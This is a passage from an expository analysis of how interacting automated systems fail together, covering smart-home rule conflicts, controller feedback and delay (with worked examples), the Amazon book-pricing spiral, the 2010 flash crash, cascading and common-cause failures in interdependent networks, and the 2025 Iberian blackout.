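The assumption can make risk scores too low or too high. A dangerous chain that resembles an ordinary app gets a score of zero. The highest-scoring chain required a heater to give off smoke, which would set off an alarm and in turn open the windows and unlock the doors. That could happen, but it seems unlikely to be the greatest risk in 135 apps.

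Wang and colleagues studied the much larger collection on IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a web service that links devices with online services such as email. In October 2018 they collected 315,393 published rules. About 65% had an action that could trigger another rule through the same service, and about 3% had one that could do so by changing the physical surroundings. The second share may be higher in a home with many heaters and motorised windows, because IFTTT also handles calendars and social media.

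The researchers could not see which rules each household had switched on together, because IFTTT keeps that private and they knew of no public data from elsewhere, so they assembled artificial households with 2 to 60 rules. When they selected popular rules more often, 66% of these households had at least one potential conflict.

The most common problem by far was duplication, in which two rules cause the same action. This can be serious if the action is a dose of medicine, but it is usually a nuisance or harmless. Wang and colleagues also treated all the rules that one author had published as if they belonged to one household. About one in five authors with at least ten rules had a conflict other than duplication. Even that figure may be too high, because people do not necessarily use every rule they publish.

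Ozmen and colleagues tested their checker, IoTSeer, in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 popular apps. It found 16 violations, and they reproduced all of them by running the devices. In one, an app started the robot vacuum cleaner when the residents left. The motion sensor detected the vacuum, so another app, meant to let people in, unlocked the door.

Simulated and real timings were close. In one test, the model predicted a violation 56 seconds after the heater came on, and in the house it happened after about 65. This is good evidence that such conflicts can physically occur. But the researchers chose the apps and staged the runs, so the 16 violations don't show how often conflicts happen in ordinary homes. Only one violation unlocked a door. Most of the others switched lights or the television on or off, or phoned the resident.

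These results show that conflicts are easy to construct and that some of them work on real hardware. None of the three studies followed households over time or counted burglaries, injuries or damage from conflicting rules. The 66% figure describes artificial rule sets, so it does not estimate the share of homes at risk. Nobody can calculate that share without data on the rules people run together.

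### Why checkers miss conflicts and raise false alarms

A checker can find conflicts only in the parts of a home that have been described to it. Zeng and Du observe that households increasingly use several platforms, each with only a partial view of the devices, and that these platforms may issue conflicting commands. They also criticise earlier work for covering only automation apps and ignoring voice commands, phone apps and manual operation. Someone who turns on a heater by hand can start the chain that opens the window, even if no rule controls the heater.

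Part of the description may also be secret. IFTTT does not publish the extra code that decides whether an action should go ahead, so Wang and colleagues could not search its rules for disabled conditions. They also had to infer many of the links between actions and triggers from short descriptions of each service. Assuming that every action in a service could set off every trigger in it would have produced 6,637 links, including one from locking a door to a rise in humidity. A trained classifier removed 72% of the false links but also missed about 9% of the real ones, and each missing link can hide a conflict.

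Words are an even less reliable guide to physical effects. IoTMon linked an app called "coffee after shower" to humidity because "shower" and "humidity" have related meanings. iRuler models a heater as raising the temperature at a fixed rate, by default one unit per time step, so a simulated heater eventually reaches any threshold, even one that a real heater in a draughty room might never reach. Ozmen and colleagues estimate that IoTMon would have raised 18 false alarms in their house, including one for the oven, which did not warm the temperature sensor enough to trigger anything.

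IoTSeer avoids many such errors by measuring each appliance's physical effects. The researchers ran each appliance for 30 minutes, seven hours in all, while sensors recorded its effects, and used the results to adjust equations for heat, sound and other properties. But the measurements apply only to the layout in which they were taken. When the researchers moved the television and the light and sound sensors, three of the physical links that had caused violations disappeared. The washing machine and the dryer, which previously could trigger a rule only in combination, could now each trigger one alone.

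The program can update its model by estimating the new distances from radio signal strength. Those estimates were wrong by 22.8% on average, and an error above 20% was enough to hide the washing machine's conflict.

Even a perfect physical model would not show what the resident wants. IoTSeer labels interactions as intended or unintended according to an app's purpose. If a vacuum cleaner triggers a rule meant for people, the interaction is unintended. But when temperature triggers a rule, the interaction usually counts as intended whatever caused the change, including when the heater triggers the rule that opens the window. IoTSeer can flag that result only through a separate policy, such as one that forbids opening the window while the heater is on. Users can correct the labels, but they have to think of the problem first.

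Ozmen and colleagues report that earlier checkers would find at most two of their 16 violations. The other 14 break policies about intention that the same paper introduced and the earlier checkers lacked. The comparison therefore depends on the choice of policies as well as on the quality of the physical models.

Another approach is to monitor the home while it runs. Ding, Hu and Cheng built IoTSafe, which captures real physical interactions and enforces safety policies on them. This avoids guessing from text whether an oven will warm a sensor, but Ozmen and colleagues object that a motion reading alone does not show whether a person or a vacuum cleaner caused it. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, for example if the system stops the door of an apparently empty house from unlocking during a fire.

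Repairs have similar drawbacks. Ding and Hu suggest adding a condition to the window rule so that the window opens only if somebody is home. The window then stays closed in an empty house, but when the residents are in, the heater can still trigger it to open and waste heat. In Ozmen and colleagues' house, adding conditions to the apps prevented 14 of the 16 violations, while moving devices or removing apps prevented all of them. If the new condition makes the door app ignore motion while the vacuum cleaner runs, the door may not unlock for a resident who comes home then.

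### Language models as checkers and authors of rules

More recent work uses language models to look for conflicts and explain them. Marghalani and colleagues describe SHACR, a system that combines a language model with a graph of the home. The graph's nodes are devices, rules and physical states, and its links show what affects what. One link records that a running vacuum cleaner sets off the motion sensor. From there SHACR can follow a path to a rule that marks someone as present, and then to a rule that unlocks the door. It explains the conflict to the resident and proposes a repair, but changes nothing until the resident approves.

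Marghalani and colleagues tested SHACR on 203 rules across 70 apartments. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that are reported. The language model scored 0.59 alone, 0.79 with the graph, and 0.95 with the graph and a few worked examples. Without the graph, the examples barely helped.

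The researchers conclude that structured knowledge matters far more than the choice of model or the wording of its instructions. That is plausible for this task, since a model can't work out from the text of two rules which plug the camera uses. The graph makes that information easier to use, but someone still has to enter the plug, the camera and the cable between them, and update the graph when a resident moves the camera.

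Language models can also write the rules. Marghalani and colleagues list AutoIoT (2024) among earlier systems; it uses a language model to generate rules and formal verification to check them. The methods in this section should work as well on those rules as on rules a resident writes, because a checker needs only the trigger, condition and action. A bigger difference may be the number of rules, since a household that can get a new rule by asking for one will probably have more of them. Going from 20 rules to 40 raises the number of pairs of rules from 190 to 780.

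## Feedback and delay between automated controllers

A heater and a motorised window that keep triggering each other form a feedback loop, but so do a working thermostat and the room it warms. Whether a disturbance dies out or grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies it. If the gain is between −1 and 1, the disturbance shrinks with every trip and eventually dies out. If the gain is above 1, the disturbance keeps growing in the same direction, and if it is below −1, the disturbance alternates in direction as it grows.

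### One controller, then two

Suppose that the server room in the office building is 10 °C too warm. At each step, a controller measures the error and applies a correction 1.2 times as large. The first correction is 12 °C, which leaves the room 2 °C too cold. The next warms it by 2.4 °C, which leaves it 0.4 °C too warm. If *x* is the error and *k* the strength of the correction, then

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*) *x*(*t*)

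The loop gain is 1 − *k*, or −0.2 in this case. The room settles for any *k* between 0 and 2, so overcorrecting by a fifth is imprecise but harmless.

The owner then adds a second, identical unit with its own controller and sensor. Both controllers measure that the room is 10 °C too warm and both remove 12 °C, so the room ends up 14 °C too cold. Both then add 16.8 °C, and it ends up 19.6 °C too warm. The loop gain is now 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. In a real room the swings would stop growing once both units reached full power, but the units would keep alternating between full heating and full cooling.

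Neither unit is faulty, and a technician who switched off either one would find that the other worked well. Controllers that are stable on their own can be unstable together, because stability depends on the combined strength of their corrections. Two controllers with *k* = 0.8 add up to 1.6, and the room settles. But a supplier who doesn't know about the other unit cannot work out the total.

Chiodo and Müller imagine a similar problem on a national scale. Several electricity companies remotely control their customers' appliances and car chargers, and each calculates that 2 am is the best time to switch them on because demand is low. If, say, demand is 100 MW below the ideal level and five companies each add 100 MW to fill the gap, demand ends up 400 MW too high. Britain already has surges when a popular television programme ends and people put their kettles on, but suppliers can prepare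 for those by studying the broadcast schedule. They would have no such schedule to warn them that the companies' systems had all chosen the same hour.

### What a delay does

Now remove the second unit and let the remaining controller act on a reading that is one step old:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*−1)

The table compares the three arrangements, all with *k* = 1.2. In each case the room was on target until the 10 °C error appeared at step 0.

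| Step | One controller | Two controllers | One controller with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 38.4 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −53.8 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 75.3 | 19.1 |

The delayed controller goes wrong between steps 2 and 3. The room is already 2 °C too cold, but the controller is still using the previous reading, when the room was 10 °C too warm, so it removes another 12 °C. Each peak in the error is larger than the last, and by step 9 the error is −25.5 °C.

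If each step multiplies the error by a number *z*, the equation becomes *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0, and the error fades only if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size. When *k* is above ¼, the solutions are complex numbers and the error oscillates. The two solutions are equal in size and their product is *k*, so each has size √*k*, and the oscillation shrinks only if *k* is below 1. When *k* is between 0 and ¼, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the error fades without oscillating. At *k* = 0 the controller does nothing, and below 0 it pushes the wrong way. The loop is therefore stable only for *k* between 0 and 1, which is half the range that was safe without a delay and no longer includes 1.2.

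Longer delays narrow the range further, lowering the limit to about 0.62 with a delay of two steps and 0.45 with three. Lengthening the thermostats' reporting interval could therefore also make a loop unstable, even if the control rule stays the same. Delays also leave less room for a second controller. With a one-step delay, a controller with *k* = 0.6 works well alone, but two of them add up to 1.2, which is above the limit.

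Data networks contain many such loops. *Mitigating Systemic Risks in Future Networks* (Manzalini, 2012) lists several mechanisms that share the same lines, including congestion control, which adjusts how fast computers send data, and dynamic routing, which chooses the path. If a line gets crowded, the senders may slow down while the routers move traffic elsewhere. The line is then nearly empty, so both may reverse. Manzalini, an engineer at Telecom Italia, warns that independently developed controllers can become unstable when accidentally coupled. He draws on earlier models and analogies with banking and ecosystems, and doesn't count failures in working networks.

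### The $23 million book

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes a loop with a positive gain. In spring 2011, a researcher in his lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen checked the page repeatedly and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. One full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

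0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

That is growth of 26.8% a day, which doubles a price in about three days. Ten cycles from bordeebook's first observed price, about $2.2 million, give a figure within $35 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. (Chiodo and Müller print profnath's multiplier as 0.9963, so their growth figure of 26.59% is slightly too low.)

Each rule made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If so, it needed a markup because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order. But with profnath's rule in place and no price cap in either program, any markup above 0.17% would have made prices rise without limit.

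At this rate, a price of $134.97 takes about 51 days to reach the peak, so anyone at either company who looked at the listing had weeks to notice the increase. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, but Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. Nobody had to buy the book, but the same multiplication in a loop that controls a heater would have a physical effect at every step.

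### Bursting in adaptive controllers

The sellers' multipliers stayed fixed, but an adaptive controller adjusts its own model of the process as it runs. A loop with such a controller can be stable for a long time and then become unstable without anyone changing it. Williams and Yampolskiy call this failure bursting.

Suppose one unit of cooling lowers the server room's temperature by 1 °C, but the controller has to estimate this figure. It divides the measured error by its estimate to decide how much cooling to apply, so a correct estimate removes the error in one step.

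During a quiet month, the error is close to zero and the controller does almost nothing. Its data then contain little information about the effect of cooling, because every estimate of that effect predicts roughly the same result. Small sensor errors can push the estimate down to 0.8 and later to 0.55 without anyone noticing. At 0.55, *k* = 1/0.55 = 1.82 and the controller overcorrects. The loop gain is −0.82, so the room still settles after a disturbance. Below 0.5, *k* exceeds 2 and the temperature starts to oscillate instead of settling.

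The oscillation then ends on its own. Large corrections produce large temperature changes, which make the effect of a unit of cooling clear, so the estimate returns to about 1 and the room temperature settles. An engineer who arrives an hour later finds the controller working normally, but the estimate can start to drift again over another quiet month.

Williams and Yampolskiy write that designers could not predict bursting because it happens only when the controller runs the real plant. They take this as evidence that greater complexity tends to increase risk, but one mechanism is weak evidence for a general tendency. They also acknowledge that engineers can reduce bursting with specific safety measures or more complex controllers, though more complex controllers bring confusing problems of their own. One simple measure would be to freeze the estimate whenever the signal varies too little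 to be informative. In a network, a second controller that works well could make the problem worse, because a steadier room provides even less information for the first controller's estimate.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Markets contain many automated controllers that respond to the same prices. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how the main US share indices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell another 5–6% in minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly.

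*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account of events, which centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2.32 pm New York time, a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long the sale took.

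High-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly) and other buyers bought the first contracts sold. Some of them sold shares or index funds at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2.45 pm the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Twenty-eight seconds later, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

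At that moment the exchange's computer paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt a feedback loop. Many investors leave stop orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. The exchange halts trading if such orders would move the price too far, in this case by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

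E-mini prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2.40 pm and 3 pm over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 pm level. By 3.08 pm, 36 minutes after the sale began, most prices were back to normal. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with letting buyers return. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but one event is not enough to establish what would have happened without the pause.

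*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the report came out, gives the simplest explanation of the crash. The first sales raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster, and this feedback caused the crash.

That loop looks weak by itself. Selling 1,000 extra contracts adds 1,000 to the volume, which raises the next minute's target by only 90, and those 90 raise the following target by about 8. The loop gain is 0.09. It would reach 1 only if each contract the program sold generated about 11 contracts of trading in total, for example because intermediaries kept selling the same contracts to one another.

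CME Group also disputed the seller's importance. It said the seller made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. The regulators' figures are consistent with the second claim. The program sold 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. According to CME Group, it finished after roughly 20 minutes, so it must have sold the other 40,000 at more than 5,000 a minute, mostly during the recovery. Fast selling alone therefore cannot explain the fall, and the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much. CME Group had an interest in the outcome, since it maintained that its own markets had worked properly.

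Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded the E-mini contract. They found that high-frequency traders' purchases and sales followed price changes in the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days, while the pattern for slower market makers changed. The two groups' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The unchanged pattern is good evidence that high-frequency programs did not suddenly begin to behave differently. They may still have contributed to the crash, because controllers that follow their usual rules can form an unstable loop. The study also does not independently support the regulators' account, which drew on an early version of the same research.

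Researchers have also proposed other explanations for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a study that found abnormal order flow for hours beforehand, and another suggesting that the usual link between E-mini and index fund prices may have broken down. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders for immediate execution, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell orders were of that type. Chiodo and Müller add that a small-time trader helped to trigger the crash by spoofing (placing large orders he intended to cancel), but they do not estimate how much of the fall he caused.

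The regulators did not name the fund group. The press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

The best-supported part of the explanation is probably that a very large automated sale took place when traders were nervous and buyers were few. How much the programs amplified one another's effects is still uncertain.

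### When more controllers help

Feedback also makes control work. A controller can keep correcting the measured error without data on whether the sun, a crowd or an open door caused it. Adding a second controller can even stabilise a system that one controller cannot.

Suppose the equipment in the server room draws more power as it gets hotter, so that without cooling the error grows by half at each step. One controller with *k* = 0.4 acting alone reduces the growth factor from 1.5 to 1.1, so the error still grows, from 10 to 11 to 12.1. Two such controllers together reduce the factor to 0.7, and the error shrinks from 10 to 7 to 4.9.

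Even the two overcorrecting units with *k* = 1.2 can share a room if, for example, they work on separate time scales. If the second unit acts only every other step, the errors run 10, −14, 2.8, −3.9, 0.8, because the first unit reduces the error before the second acts again. A larger separation is better, which is why an energy manager that changes set points once an hour can usually work with thermostats that react within a minute.

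Limiting how much the second unit can change the temperature also helps. With a limit of 1 °C per step, the errors are 10, −3, 1.6 and −1.3 °C, and then they keep swinging by about 1.25 °C either way but no longer grow. A limit on each action does not work, however, if the actions can accumulate, as MCAS's stabiliser movements did on the 737 MAX.

The most direct remedy is for the controllers to exchange data on what they are doing. If each unit receives a signal that the other is running and applies half the correction, the total is 1.2 and the errors are again 10, −2, 0.4. But this makes the units depend on the link between them. If it fails and each unit operates as if it were alone, both apply the full correction again.

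Manzalini proposes that a higher-level controller coordinate the others. Each controller gets a score for how well it meets its own goal, and the higher-level controller searches for the settings that give the best combined score. In his example, one program adds network capacity to carry more traffic and another removes it to save money, and the combined score is the benefit minus the cost. He conjectures that optimising this score keeps the network stable, but offers no proof or trial. His method also requires somebody to know every controller, and Chiodo and Müller say this knowledge is missing when systems collide.

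### The small-gain condition

Control theory has a more general test that does not require knowledge of each controller's internal rules. Define a component's gain as the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input. Suppose component A has gain *a*, component B has gain *b*, and each feeds the other. If a disturbance of size *d* enters at A, the total signal *S* entering A consists of the disturbance and whatever comes back through B:

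*S* ≤ *d* + *abS*

If *ab* is less than 1, this rearranges to

*S* ≤ *d* / (1 − *ab*)

Under the small-gain condition, the signal in a feedback loop stays within a fixed limit if the product of the components' maximum gains is less than 1. One component may therefore amplify signals as long as the other weakens them enough. With gains of 2 and 0.4, for example, the product is 0.8 and the signal can never exceed five times the disturbance. The limit holds for any fixed delay, since a delay changes when a signal arrives but not its size. Two suppliers could in principle check the condition by each publishing a maximum gain, while keeping their code secret.

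The guarantee applies only if each component is stable alone and its stated gain holds for every input it could receive, including faulty readings, and after every software update. There must also be no other path between the components. If A's output returns through B with a gain of 0.6 and also through C with a gain of 0.6, each loop passes the test alone, but together they can return 1.2 times the signal. An engineer who doesn't know that warm air from one room reaches another room's sensor will leave that path out of the calculation.

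The test also rejects many good designs, because it depends only on the size of a signal and not on whether the feedback opposes the error. In the first server-room example, the room keeps all the heat it receives, so even a tiny steady input makes the error grow without limit, and the room's gain is infinite. Every controller therefore fails the test, including one with *k* = 0.5, which halves the error at each step.

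Meeting the condition does not guarantee a useful result, either. If each bookseller had set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, the product of the two factors would have been 0.9966. The loop would have met the condition, but the price would have halved about every 200 days, falling toward zero.

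## Failures that spread and failures with a common cause

In a cascade, one component's failure causes another to fail. A cascade dies out if each failure causes fewer than one more on average, much as a feedback loop settles if every trip round it shrinks the disturbance. In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of one shared source, without any of them causing another to fail.

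In a cascade, a heater in the office building might short-circuit and trip a breaker that also supplies the server that checks badges, so the doors stop opening. A faulty update that stops every thermostat on the same night is a common-cause failure. Either way the caretaker finds several dead devices, but the remedies differ. A separate circuit for the badge server would have stopped the cascade but would not have protected the thermostats from the update. Thermostats from two suppliers would have kept some floors warm after the update, but a badge server from another supplier would still have lost power when the breaker tripped.

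### How far a cascade spreads

Let each failure cause *R* further failures on average. One initial failure then causes *R* failures, which cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

An *R* of 0.5 gives an expected total of 2, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. A small reduction in *R* therefore matters most when *R* is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.90 cuts the expected total by 90%, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.41 cuts the total by about 15%.

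The formula assumes that *R* is the same at every stage and that the network never runs out of working components. In a power grid, each lost line pushes more current onto the remaining lines, so *R* can rise as the cascade continues. A cascade in a building with 50 devices cannot spread to 100.

Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. With *R* = 0.9, about 41% of initial failures cause nothing else, although the average total is 10. The standard deviation is 30, because a few very large cascades account for much of the average. At *R* = 1, the probability of a cascade of *r* failures is proportional to *r*^(−3/2), according to *Understanding Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2010), so a cascade ten times as large is only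 about 32 times as rare.

Even when *R* is above 1, most cascades can stop early. With *R* = 1.1, about 82% die out, and the rest continue until they run short of components. Such a network has a 38% chance of surviving five separate faults without a runaway cascade, so a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that *R* is below 1.

Analysts can estimate *R* from outage records by sorting the outages into generations and dividing the number in one generation by the number in the generation before. If 200 initial outages led to 60 in the next generation, *R* for that step is 0.3. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) describes this method and also maps which outages tend to follow which. The resulting network looks very different from the grid itself, so an engineer who checks only the neighbours of a failed line may miss the component that fails next.

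*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the calculation to several types of outage. Suppose each power failure causes, on average, 0.5 further power failures and 0.4 failures in the communication network that controls the grid. Each communication failure causes 0.5 failures in its own network and 0.4 in the grid. Either network alone would have an *R* of 0.5 and an expected total of 2 failures, but together they have an *R* of 0.9 and an expected total of 10. (When the figures are less symmetrical, the largest eigenvalue of the table of averages replaces *R*.) As with the two cooling units in the server room, testing either network by itself would understate the risk.

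### The interdependent-network model

The best-known theory of such pairs comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. In their example, each station in a power network needs one computer in a communication network to control it, and that computer needs electricity from the same station. Within each network, the links between nodes are random.

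The model assumes that a node works only while it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. A cascade then runs as follows:

1. A random failure removes some of the power stations.
2. The computers that depend on those stations fail.
3. The loss of stations breaks the power network into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece fail, and so do their computers.
4. The loss of computers breaks up the communication network, whose links run differently. Computers outside its largest piece fail, and so do their stations.
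5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no more nodes fail.

Let *p* be the fraction of stations that survive step 1, *k* the average number of links per node, and *S* the fraction of all nodes still working at the end. In a single network, a node works if it survives the initial failure and has at least one link to the working cluster. The probability of having no such link is e^(−*kS*), so

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

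In the coupled pair, a station and its computer must both have such a link:

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

When *S* is small, 1 − e^(−*kS*) is roughly *kS*. The equation for one network becomes *S* ≈ *pkS*, so a working cluster can exist, however small, until *p* falls to 1/*k*. The equation for the pair becomes *S* ≈ *pk*²*S*². As *S* approaches zero, the right-hand side shrinks much faster than the left, so no very small cluster can survive. The pair therefore goes from a sizeable working cluster to none at all. This happens at *p* ≈ 2.4554/*k*, when *S* is still about 1.2564/*k*. (The paper's abstract prints 2.445, but its equations give 2.4554.)

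If nodes have four links on average, part of a single large network stays connected until 75% of its nodes are gone. But the coupled pair collapses once about 39% of the stations are gone, and 31% of all nodes are still working just before that point.

In these equations, a cascade can also seem to be ending shortly before it destroys the whole system. If the initial failure removes 38% of the stations, the pair settles with 37% of its nodes working. If it removes 40%, the working share falls in successive stages to 53%, 43%, 39%, 36%, 34%, 33%, 31%, 30%, 28%, 27%, 25%, 22%, 18%, 11% and then zero. A single network would have stopped at 53%. The cascade appears to be ending when the share is near 30%, because each stage then lowers it by only one or two percentage points.

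In a single network, hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make random failures less harmful because they hold the rest together. Coupling also reverses this effect in the model, because a hub may depend on a node with only one or two links and fails when that node gets cut off.

In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Havlin, Araújo and colleagues illustrate the theory with Italy's nationwide blackout of September 2003, which they attribute to coupling between the power and communication networks. Their map shows a typical run of the model on Italian network data, in which one failed power station disables four servers and the damage then passes back and forth until more than half the system is down. Because the map does not reconstruct the order in which equipment failed that night, it is weak evidence that the real blackout spread this way.

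### How much coupling is harmful

In practice, not every node depends on the other network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let some nodes work independently, like a server with an emergency power supply. When few nodes depend on the other network, failures still pass back and forth, but the share of nodes still working declines gradually instead of dropping suddenly to zero. With four links per node, the decline becomes sudden when half the nodes in each network depend on the other, according to Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*.

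A node may also have more than one supporter. Yağan, Qian and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Interconnecting Links in Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave each node two supporting nodes in the other network, and let it keep working as long as one of them worked. This recovers more than half of the robustness that coupling took away:

| Arrangement, with four links per node | Surviving fraction *p* at collapse | Initial loss that causes collapse |
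|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.250 | 75% |
| Coupled pair, one supporter per node | 0.614 | 39% |
| Coupled pair, two supporters per node | 0.414 | 59% |

Bashan and colleagues argue that random networks make partial coupling look too safe, because a link in them can join any two nodes, whereas power lines and cables mostly join nearby places. When the researchers replaced the random networks with square lattices, in which each node links only to its neighbours, even a small amount of coupling made the collapse abrupt. With half the nodes coupled, the lattices collapsed when about half of the original network was still connected.

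However, that result also depends on the lattice model's assumption that a node's supporter can be anywhere on the map. A real server usually gets its electricity from somewhere nearby, as in Havlin and colleagues' map of Italy. Two neighbouring nodes that fail together spread less damage to distant parts of the network than two nodes that are far apart.

A deeper objection is that all these models treat failure as a loss of connection. Electricity follows the laws of Ohm and Kirchhoff, so when a line fails, its current moves to parallel paths and may overload a line hundreds of kilometres away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared connection-based measures with simulated blackouts on a standard test network and 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America. The loss of connections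 after a random failure correlated only weakly with the size of the blackout (0.21, where 1 is a perfect match). Many disturbances that cut less than 10% of the connections between generators and the rest of the network caused very large blackouts.

Including the physics can reverse the conclusion about coupling. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues simulated the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes, and an artificial communication network of similar shape. They removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link. A working link let a control centre see overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed.

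They tried three versions of this control system. In the ideal version, batteries kept the communication nodes working through a power failure. In the non-ideal version, a node that lost half its local electricity supply had a 50% chance of losing communication. In both of these versions, more coupling made the grid more robust, and full coupling was best. In the vulnerable version, the loss of a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers at the same place, and more coupling did steadily more harm, as in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues.

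Whether a link helps or harms therefore depends on what a component does when the link fails. If the component keeps working, the link can help stop a cascade and does little damage when it breaks. If the component shuts down, every link is another way for the cascade to spread. Korkali and colleagues consider this second case unrealistic because grid operators design against it. That may be fair for a national grid with battery-backed control equipment, but it isn't true of every network of connected devices.

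Links that carry load have a different trade-off. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds that a few connections help because a neighbouring network can absorb excess load, but too many let in the neighbour's own overloads more easily and make the largest cascades more frequent. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, however, either no coupling or full coupling was always best. This disagreement is a reason to distrust general claims, such as the claim about AI in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) that greater interconnectedness raises the risk of failures spreading to other systems.

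### Three checks with a shared weakness

Cutting links does nothing against a common cause, because the failures don't travel along them. Suppose the server room has three overheating cut-outs, any one of which can switch off the power, and each fails to work 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each cut-out's failures come from a source that disables all three, such as a mistake in their common firmware. The shared source then has a probability of 0.001, and the separate failures of each cut-out have a probability of about 0.009. The probability that all three fail becomes

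0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The protection is a thousand times worse than the owner believes, although each cut-out is exactly as reliable as before.

Adding a fourth cut-out of the same type would reduce the probability calculated by assuming independent failures to one in a hundred million, but the true probability would stay at about one in a thousand. Better components help equally little if they reduce only the separate failures. Reducing the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the true probability to about one in ten thousand. This usually requires a cut-out that works on a different principle, such as a fuse that melts at a set temperature and has no firmware.

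Testing each cut-out separately cannot reveal the problem, since each fails 1% of the time in either case. The owner would have to test all three together, and would expect to see only one joint failure in a thousand tests. In practice people often have to judge the shared portion from the design, by asking what the components have in common. They may share a power supply, a maintenance contractor, a wrong assumption in the specification or a cloud service, as in the Amazon outage of October 2025. Different language models may also tend to make the same errors.

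For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a shared source always disables all three components. If a source disables only two, the third still provides protection, so the true risk depends on which components share which weakness.

A common cause can also start a cascade. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) studies blackouts that begin with several related failures instead of one. Under the simple formula, *n* initial failures lead to an expected total of *n*/(1 − *R*). If a faulty update disables 20 devices in a network with an *R* of 0.9, the expected total is 200 failures.

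### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12.32 pm on 28 April 2025, power plants in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. Within about 90 seconds, continental Spain and Portugal had lost their entire electricity supply, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The cascade spread through voltage. Generators can help control voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. If a plant that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. High voltage can damage equipment, so each plant has a protection system that automatically disconnects it above a set voltage. This protects the plant but can push the voltage higher for the plants that remain connected.

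More than 2.5 GW of wind, solar and solar-thermal generation suddenly disconnected, causing excessive voltage, according to the trade digest Power Peak Digest, which summarised the investigators' earlier factual report. Voltage rose above 435 kV on the 400 kV network as the cascade developed. The investigators linked some of the early disconnections to protection systems but could not yet explain others.

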